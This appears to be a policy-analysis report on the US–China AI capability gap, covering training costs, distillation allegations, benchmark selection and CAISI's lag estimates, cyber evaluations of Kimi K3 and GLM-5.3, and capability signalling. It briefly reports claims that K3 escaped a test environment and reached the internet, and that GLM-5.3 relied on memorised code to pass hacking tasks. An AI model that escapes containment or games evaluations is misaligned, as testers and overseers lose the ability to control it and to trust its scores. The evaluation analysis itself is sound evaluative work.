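| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
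| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Further training after the main run | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the hours come to about 57 days. The hours are also physically plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula above, training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second over the main run, roughly a third of an H800's peak speed at the 16-bit precision common in training.

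The cost estimate is less certain than the count of GPU hours because it depends on an assumed hourly price. At $3 an hour the same run would cost $8.4 million, and neither that figure nor the reported one is what DeepSeek actually paid. The reported total also leaves out staff, data, the purchase of the chips and everything before the final run. DeepSeek said in the report that the total excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments on architecture, algorithms and data.

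Many readers dropped these qualifications in January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes how DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January under a licence that allowed free reproduction and broad reuse. Commentators applied the $5.6 million figure for V3's training run to R1 and compared it with American companies' spending on data centres, which covered years of investment in equipment that would train and serve many models. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value.

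In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at about $294,000. Like the V3 figure, this was calculated at $2 per GPU-hour and excludes the earlier research.

The low cost figure for V3 was informative, because V3 was strong for the compute used to train it. But it was a mistake to read the figure as the cost of building a company that could make V3. At V3's ratio of GPU hours to operations, V4-Pro's main run would have taken about 7.9 million H800 hours, or $16 million at the same rental price. That estimate assumes the same chips and efficiency, neither of which DeepSeek has confirmed, and calling it the cost of V4 would be misleading for the same reason.

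### Distillation as a hidden input

American officials say the $5.6 million figure also obscures the copying of American models. Their main allegations appear in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. (CISA is the government's cybersecurity agency and is unrelated to CAISI.) The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly pooled premium accounts and used proxy services to get round geographic restrictions. The agencies say distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI.

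The advisory's charge is plausible in general. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar accusations, and OpenAI has since linked people at Moonshot to a campaign to extract hidden reasoning. But the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without giving account records or samples of copied output, and some details are inconsistent.

The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight came out after R1, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also came out after that period. The list can't be right as written, though the agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025.

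The advisory also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, then suspended access for almost three weeks. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. It could have trained K3 on copied data in that time, but probably only in the last stage of training, well after it had built most of the model.

The volume of copied data also doesn't settle how much copying helped. Ten billion tokens would be 0.03 percent of the data in V4-Pro's main run. At $15 per million, the price Moonshot charges for K3's output, they would cost $150,000, compared with V3's $5.6 million. But training on a good answer from a stronger model can help far more than training on a random web page, and the biggest saving may be the research the company no longer has to do. The advisory calls the $5.6 million "misleading" because it omits the cost of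 distilled data. That omission looks small on volume alone, but replacing the data might cost a lot, and nobody outside the companies can calculate how much.

The word "distillation" in a Chinese technical report can also mislead. DeepSeek trained more than ten of its own specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then trained V4 to imitate them all. Its method compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to every possible next token, which American companies don't provide through their public services. The copying that the agencies allege would be a different process, in which a company collects another model's written answers and trains on them. In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's models on purpose but said V3's web data contained many answers written by those models.

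Some people treat the lag itself as evidence of distillation. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying on the day of the advisory: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." The reasoning is that a copier must wait for the original and then spend a few months collecting outputs, training and releasing, so it would always trail by about that long, whereas an independent rival would sometimes move ahead.

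A steady lag can arise without any copying. If American companies use four times as much training compute as Chinese ones, and both sides quadruple their compute every year, Chinese companies reach each level of compute exactly a year after the Americans. Published ideas shorten the lag. DeepSeek's V4 report credits OpenAI's open-weight model for a technique that stabilised training. DeepSeek also trained V4 with an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) that Moonshot had shown how to use at scale, and K3 in turn includes a version of an attention method that DeepSeek introduced. Simply knowing that an American company has succeeded at something also saves rivals from dead ends. The actual lag has varied, with Epoch's estimates ranging from four to 14 months.

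Skills that American companies withhold from the public are a better test of copying, because a company that relied on copying would fall further behind on them. Epoch finds that open-weight models lag by longer on cyber skills. This is consistent with copying, but it could also be because Chinese companies put less effort into training models to hack.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry said the allegations lacked evidence and legal basis, called distillation a neutral technique used across the industry, and accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers distil Chinese models. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry defended the practice more than it denied it. The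 double standard is also less clear than the ministry claims, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits broad reuse, while American companies' terms of use forbid what the agencies describe.

If the core allegation is true, outsiders should lower their estimate of what a Chinese company could do on its own, but not of what its model can do, since K3 can write the same attack code whether or not it was trained on another model's answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 among the models that Z.ai had allegedly distilled by the middle of the year. If so, GLM-5.2's much-praised match with Opus 4.8 would be weak evidence about Z.ai's own research. But a company can't learn from copied answers how to keep a 2.8-trillion-parameter model stable during training, so some of the skill behind K3 must be Moonshot's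 own.

The American response to distillation could make it harder for Beijing to judge American models. Help Net Security reports that the agencies recommend moving suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them. One warning sign is round-the-clock use without human variation, which a long benchmark run would also show. A Chinese institute testing a closed American model could therefore score a weaker one without knowing it and underestimate the American lead.

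### Why companies publish, and whether China's are closing up

DeepSeek's V4 report lists all its authors, which helps the company recruit, because researchers can build a reputation on named public work and staff at closed companies often can't. Open weights also encourage adoption by foreign customers who would hesitate to send data to a Chinese service, because they can run the model on their own machines. Publication also brings free help. Moonshot worked with outside companies and volunteer programmers to get K3 running, and it contributed code to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

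Prestige matters to companies and officials. Moonshot boasts that its models were the largest open ones in nine of the 12 months before K3. Beijing's city government publicised K3's launch in Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

Labs also have practical reasons to withhold details. A detailed recipe helps competitors, a list of data sources can attract copyright claims, and a closed model is easier to charge for. Chinese companies have another reason not to name their chips. American officials allege that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled chips, so disclosure could expose a supplier or invite new restrictions. A company that obtained its chips legally might stay silent for the same reason, so the omission doesn't prove smuggling.

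Some Chinese companies became more guarded in 2026. DeepSeek left information out of its V4 report, and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Moonshot's licence for K3 may be a smaller step in the same direction. Moonshot released K2 under a lightly modified MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software, and Lv describes K3's licence the same way. But the K3 model card lists the licence as "other", according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, and the independent notes on K3 also say it is not an MIT licence.

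Moonshot also has less need to attract users with low prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that, unlike R1, K3 was not priced as a discount substitute. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it lacked the compute to meet demand. That shortage could make the company more or less willing to publish its weights. Publishing them lets others serve the customers Moonshot can't, but it also gives away business that Moonshot might want once it has more chips.

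Official statements in 2026 favoured openness. In its September reply, the Commerce Ministry said China had encouraged companies to share open models with the world, including American firms. The authorities could still discourage publication privately, since they review models before release. Such pressure might show up as a change in the gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after launch, meeting its own deadline.

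## Selective benchmark reporting and independent retests

A company can publish only accurate test scores and still give a false picture of how its model compares with a rival's, because it chooses the tests, the rival models and the conditions. Independent testers don't share the company's motives, but they make the same choices. The estimate that China is eight months behind comes from one such retest, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4.

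### How accurate scores can mislead

When Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark built around real software vulnerabilities. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that the model did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. A reader who saw only the CyberGym result would have concluded that China was ahead.

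Rankings also depend on which rivals are available. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because several American companies had released new models. A company also can't compare its model with one it can't use. By DeepSeek's own data, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, but only selected partners could test it.

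The same model can also score differently on the same questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's maths scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without a short prompt, recommended by Z.ai, that tells it how to lay out its answers. Scores also depend on how long the model may reason, how many tokens it may use and which tools it has. Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding applied only "under similar token consumption", a condition that removes any advantage a rival gains by working for longer.

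Contamination, which is harder to see, happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall a solution instead of working it out. This can happen without cheating by developers, because people discuss popular benchmarks all over the web. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, examined GLM-5.3's successful runs on hacking tasks and found that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of them, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also used memorised code.

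Testers guard against contamination with held-out benchmarks, whose questions they keep private. But outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the test, so they have to trust whoever wrote it.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

In April 2026 CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI says it committed to the list beforehand rather than picking tests by their results. Two were held-out: PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself, and a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside companies may have seen. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

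| Test | Skill | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
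| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | No score | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition maths | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined ability, in points | All nine | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

These results show how selective reporting can mislead. On six of the nine tests, V4 scores about as well as Opus 4.6, averaging 88 percent to Opus's 87. On the other three (the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), V4 averages 41 percent and Opus 56. A company that published only the six could truthfully say its model matched a two-month-old American one. CAISI used all nine and placed V4 level with GPT-5, which is six months older than Opus 4.6.

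The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 also varies greatly from test to test. V4 scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, against 96 for GPT-5.5, but 44 percent on PortBench, against 78. GPQA-Diamond is now so easy for leading models that their scores can't differ much.

V4 did well on many public tests and badly on the two held-out ones, but this doesn't establish contamination. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern, with 73 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41 percent on the private PortBench. Either both models benefited from leaked questions or PortBench is harder, and CAISI's data don't show which. V4 also did poorly on the hacking challenges, which are public.

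V4 compared well on price. CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability that didn't cost much more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

### How scores become a lag in months

CAISI combines the scores with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to mark exams. The theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions:

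chance of solving a task = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The odds of success, the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing, are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability.

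CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

ratio of odds = 10^(460 / 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are therefore about 14 times V4's. Each score has a 95 percent margin of error of ±28 points, and if those errors are independent, the ratio is roughly between 11 and 18.

A fourteenfold difference in odds can mean a large or a small difference in the percentage of tasks solved. V4 has about a 7 percent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving. V4's chance is 39 percent where GPT-5.5's is 90 percent, and 88 percent where GPT-5.5's is 99 percent. An index of easy questions will therefore show a narrow gap between the same two models, which is one reason percentage gaps mislead.

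To convert points to months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. It fits one straight line through the American models that set a new record when they came out and another through the Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the time since the American frontier was where the Chinese frontier is now. V4's 800 points correspond to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the lag is about eight months.

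From GPT-5's level to GPT-5.5's 1260 points, the American frontier rose about 460 points in a little over eight months, or about 55 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin on V4's score equals only about two weeks of progress. But the rise was uneven, with about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 260 more by April. The fitted line smooths over such jumps, so an estimate to the nearest month would be too precise.

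CAISI's next full assessment is a further reason for caution. It found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, apparently two months shorter than in April, although GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests given to both. The exception was hacking, where GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4 scored 32.

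CAISI also changed the tests in its fit for GLM-5.2. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and added a benchmark for writing software attacks. Some of the two months may therefore come from the change in tests rather than from Chinese progress.

### Objections to CAISI's estimates

The most obvious objection is that the judge belongs to one of the competitors. When CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* records. CAISI belongs to NIST, the government's standards agency, which is part of Lutnick's department. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now includes ensuring American dominance of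 international standards. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name.)

Politics may also affect which results get published. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked about reports that the government had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing tests of censorship in Chinese models. An earlier CAISI evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, had found the model highly censored in Chinese and much less so in English. Fixing the list of tests in advance doesn't prevent selective reporting if someone can later withhold the results.

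CAISI can partly answer this objection. It published every score, including the maths tests on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that V4 was usually cheaper. Anyone can download V4 and rerun the public tests. UK AISI also tests Chinese models separately, and in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, as CAISI had found. A Chinese official may still have doubts because Britain is an American ally, but the matching result makes a simple error or a rigged test less likely.

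Other safeguards are weaker than they look. CAISI published its list of tests together with the results, so outsiders cannot verify that it committed to them in advance. CAISI had used four of the nine tests in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, but not the three on which V4 trailed Opus 4.6 most. Held-out questions are also less private when CAISI tests American models. It ran V4 on its own servers, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. But according to its account of the GLM-5.2 tests, it reaches American models through cloud services, so the questions leave CAISI's systems, though nothing suggests that anyone has trained on them.

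Another objection is that a different mix of tests would give a different answer. CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight. In the V4 evaluation, hacking and abstract reasoning had one test each, while maths had three. As a result, the three tests on which V4 trailed Opus 4.6 most carried about half the weight, despite being a third of the tests.

CAISI's weighting is still defensible. Three of the nine tests cover such similar high-school maths that counting each separately would give the subject a third of the total. Every model in the table also scored at least 90 percent on them, so they do little to show which model is better. V4 did comparatively well on the two tests that came from OpenAI, FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, which suggests that they did not favour OpenAI's own models. No single weighting is correct, because a government that worries mainly about cyberattacks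 should weight the tests differently from one that worries about exports.

Other indices show a much smaller gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the American lead on LiveBench fell from about 9 percent in May to 3 percent after DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash came sixth in September. But only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, so the 3 percent figure reflects one strong model, not the Chinese industry. Tom's Hardware reports that the tests Artificial Analysis added to its index, on which Chinese models did worse, include one that measures how often a model makes things up.

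An index that shows a small gap may accurately reflect that the best Chinese models are nearly as useful as the best American ones for ordinary questions. CAISI's tests are better evidence of how well a model handles long and unfamiliar tasks.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot released the weights. The K3 scores for the simulated attack and ExploitBench in the previous section come from this assessment.

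The simulation, called The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. An attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to win, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path to the goal. K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts, which shows that it could attack a small, badly protected company by itself, but not that it could beat a well-guarded one.

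The other test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3's 32 percent includes partial credit for reaching milestones. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models averaged 20. K3 looks like a steady improvement on GLM-5.2, which scored 24 percent, when partial credit is counted, but it looks far behind the strongest American models on arbitrary code execution.

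If the American models' safeguards had not been switched off, refusals would have counted as failures and made those models look weaker than they are. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore measures the models' capabilities rather than the help the public can get from them. A criminal without special access could find K3 more useful than a stronger American model that refuses.

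K3's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few evaluations, so its overall hacking score has a wider margin of error than other models'. ExploitBench scores can also vary between runs. CAISI's own assessment that month gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent rather than 24, a difference about a third as large as K3's reported lead over GLM-5.2.

K3 did much worse on hacking tests than its rank on general tests that month would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers on general knowledge and programming. A lack of effort on hacking could also explain the gap.

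### Elicitation and lower bounds

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. When a model fails a task, the tester learns only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that budget. Someone else might get it to succeed with a better prompt, more tokens, a hundred attempts or further training. A test therefore usually gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A tester who didn't know about the Z.ai prompt, for example, would have underrated GLM-5.2.

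K3 scored zero in 41 attempts on ExploitBench. If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each would still fail all of them about one time in 20. An attacker who can keep trying at those odds is dangerous. K3's testers also stopped each attempt at The Last Ones after 100 million tokens, but real attackers can use as many as they can afford.

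Weak elicitation might explain part of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, but that test is multiple-choice and needs no tools. Two of the three tests on which V4 did worst, PortBench and the hacking challenges, are agentic, so the results depend heavily on the software that lets a model run commands and see their output. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and the same token budget. That is fair in one sense, but the software may suit some models better than others, and DeepSeek would know better than CAISI how to get the most from V4. Weak elicitation can't be the whole explanation, because V4 also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, which is not agentic.

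CAISI also removed the separate filters around American models but left in place the refusals that developers train into the models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its refusals, so the gap between the published score and what a determined attacker could achieve may be larger for Chinese models than for American ones.

A benchmark score is not a reliable lower bound on a model's ability if the model has seen the answers or cheats. Khanna's letter cites reports that K3 escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet, where it could have looked for solutions. A score obtained this way may overstate what the model can do by itself. An analyst comparing two countries has to judge which error is larger for each side's models, understatement or overstatement, and can't do that from a single score.

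### Retests of GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. Anthropic, the American company with most at stake, then ran its own test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). A difference of six successes could easily be chance.

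Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones, but it gains nothing commercially by admitting that a Chinese company has matched one of its best-known models. Contamination is a bigger worry, because ExploitBench's flaws are public and a model that Z.ai finished months after Mythos Preview may have trained on more material about them. Memorised code helped in most of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

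Anthropic's figures also can't be compared with those from the joint K3 test. Mythos Preview succeeded in 14 percent of Anthropic's attempts, while the leading American models in the joint test achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the flaws. The models, the budgets or the definition of success must have differed, so only comparisons within one tester's results mean much.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports the finding of a large jump since June, but not the reported match with Mythos Preview.

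In a joint report with the House's China committee on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited the match with Mythos Preview and concluded that one could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and nearly six months after Anthropic's staff began using it. Counted from first internal use, the American lead on this one benchmark would be close to the six months the committee rejected, minus however long Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back before release.

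## Deliberate signals: when states and labs reveal or hide capability

A test can show roughly what a model can do, but not why the developer revealed the model or chose that day to do so. Governments have made similar choices about secret weapons for decades, and political scientists have studied how they decide.

### The trade-off between secrecy and display

In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) study what they call clandestine capabilities, which rely on a weakness that the enemy could repair. A software exploit, for example, may stop working once the enemy finds out about it, whereas a tank still works. A government that keeps such a capability secret can't use it to impress or deter a rival, but if it reveals the capability, the rival may fix the weakness. Green and Long (2017) point out in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that asserting the capability exists doesn't solve the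 problem, because the rival will probably not believe it.

According to Green and Long, a state is more willing to reveal a capability when it has other ways to do the same job and the rival would find it hard to respond. In a 2021 podcast from the journal International Security, Long said that a state can reveal a capability "all day long" if both conditions hold. A unique capability that the rival could easily counter should stay secret.

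They also think that states gain most from revealing capabilities in peacetime, because in a crisis a rival can back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, see more use in revealing capabilities during a crisis, which can replace military action, reduce the risks of a standoff or make up for weakness on the battlefield.

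One of Green and Long's cases is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the US could track these submarines, which gave it a rare source of warning about Soviet plans for war. American officials kept the tracking secret because they thought the Soviets could counter it fairly easily. A spy ring around John Walker, who served in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviets. They then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines close to home, where they could protect them.

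The United States needed years to recover some of this ability. By the 1980s American officials were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew why they needed them, so naval chiefs discussed tracking much more openly, including before Congress. A former official said the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb. Long thinks this worked fairly well. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to tire of the competition, so the case is better evidence of when states reveal capabilities than of whether revealing them works.

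States can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as Holmes (2020) recommends in *Article Review 145*. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false details.

### Reveals meant to provoke

Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, argues that Washington should plan such reveals deliberately. He wants officials to consider how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy would react, how quickly and at what cost the rival could respond, and how easily America could then take the next step. In his account, a reveal can be useful because it provokes a response.

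A "dead end" reveal tempts a rival to spend money on something useless. The Soviets built the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile to counter fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which never entered service. Both were poorly suited to stopping the low-flying bombers that America deployed. The United States may not have intended this waste, since it had serious plans for some of the aircraft it cancelled.

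In 1983 and 1984 the Pentagon ran four tests of an interceptor meant to hit an incoming warhead, and planned a deliberate deception as part of them. Officials would blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. For the fourth test, officials removed the self-destruct mechanism but illuminated the target to help the interceptor's sensors find it, and they announced a success. The Pentagon later dropped the deception, partly because discovery would have damaged Soviet belief in American technology generally.

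An AI company or government could hint at a breakthrough it hasn't made so that a rival wastes scarce chips pursuing it. Outsiders would soon expose a bluff about a released model, but one about an internal model could last for months.

A state may also reveal a capability for reasons unrelated to its rival. In August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth technology, which shocked the programme's managers. Mahnken explains that Brown did this partly to deflect election-year criticism of President Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber. A Soviet analyst who assumed that the timing was aimed at Moscow would have missed much of the explanation.

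### Cheap talk, costly signals and silence

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and nobody can check it. It can still be informative if speaker and listener want the same thing. When Anthropic warns a software company about a flaw in its code, the company has reason to believe the warning because both want the flaw fixed. Rivals have much less reason to believe each other.

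A costly signal is more convincing because sending it would cost a bluffer too much. A company that refuses to sell a powerful model gives up revenue, which is some evidence that it believes its own warnings. But the signal is weak if the company lacks the chips to serve the model anyway, because it then gives up little revenue. Evidence that others can check can be convincing even when it costs little to provide. Publishing a model's weights costs a company little directly, but people who download them can test the model and find out if it performs badly.

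If companies can prove how good their results are, observers may be able to learn a lot from silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this idea in 1981, and economists call the result "unraveling". Suppose many companies have private test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. They can't fake their scores, and they all want to look strong. If nobody publishes, observers assume each company scored 50, the average, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Observers then assume the silent companies average 25, so every company above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the very weakest stay silent.

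This breaks down when publishing is costly. Suppose it costs a company the equivalent of c points, because publication helps competitors or attracts new regulation. If every company below some score t stays silent, observers assume that the silent ones average t/2. A company with exactly t is indifferent between publishing and staying silent:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If a company loses 10 points by publishing, companies below 20 stay silent. If it loses 30 points, companies below 60 stay silent, and if it loses 50 or more, nobody publishes.

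The result also fails when observers can't tell whether a company has anything to publish. Suppose a share q of companies have no score because they haven't finished testing, and publication is free. Companies with scores below this threshold can hide among them:

t = 100 × √q / (1 + √q)

If a quarter of companies have no score, the threshold is about 33. Half of all companies then stay silent, and observers can't tell which of them have poor results and which have none.

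An AI company's silence is weak evidence of either strength or weakness, because disclosure has drawbacks and outsiders often don't know whether the company has a finished model. Treating silence as a sign of weakness also assumes that every company wants to look strong, but a Chinese company that fears tighter export controls may prefer to look weak. Weakness is harder to prove than strength, because a company can show that its model is good by letting others test it, but a low score may only mean that it didn't try hard.

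### Huawei's phone and the commerce secretary

On 29 August 2023 Huawei put its Mate 60 Pro phone on sale while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was in Beijing. Her department enforces American controls on chip exports. The same day, she said she had rebuffed an appeal from Chinese leaders to ease controls on technology with possible military uses, according to an AP report in Fortune (2023). The phone probably contained a 7-nanometre chip made by the Chinese company SMIC. ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) called the chip a real achievement under the controls.

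The way Huawei sold the phone suggests that the timing was deliberate. The phone appeared in online shops without warning, TechCentral reported, and Asia Times noted that Huawei gave almost no background information about it. Huawei had planned the formal launch for 25 September, according to Global Voices (2023), so that was the obvious date to start sales. Bill Bishop of the China newsletter Sinocism called the release an "orchestrated snub", and ChinaTalk agreed. China had also revealed its J-20 stealth fighter, supposedly by accident, while Defense Secretary Robert Gates was visiting.

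State media exploited the coincidence. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, wrote that Raimondo should hear the public's enthusiasm and that it should affect Washington's position. But this coverage came after the launch and doesn't show that officials planned the timing. Verdict reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Huawei chose the date itself. Huawei also had commercial reasons to sell early, since a surprise release generates free publicity, and the first batch sold out in a day.

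The timing seems more likely than not to have been deliberate, but the Chinese government need not have ordered it. The US government had put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, so the company had its own reasons to embarrass Raimondo.

Huawei couldn't sell the phone and keep the chip secret, because anyone could buy one and take it apart. The company could choose only the release date and the amount of publicity. The reveal also alarmed the US commerce secretary, a drawback that Green and Long would predict. At a Senate hearing in October, Raimondo called reports about the chip "incredibly disturbing" and said she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*).

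### DeepSeek's R1 on inauguration day

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Wang and da Silva in *DeepSeek* that the date was deliberate. He argued that the timing and message suited the Chinese government, which wanted people to think that export controls don't work and that America no longer leads in AI.

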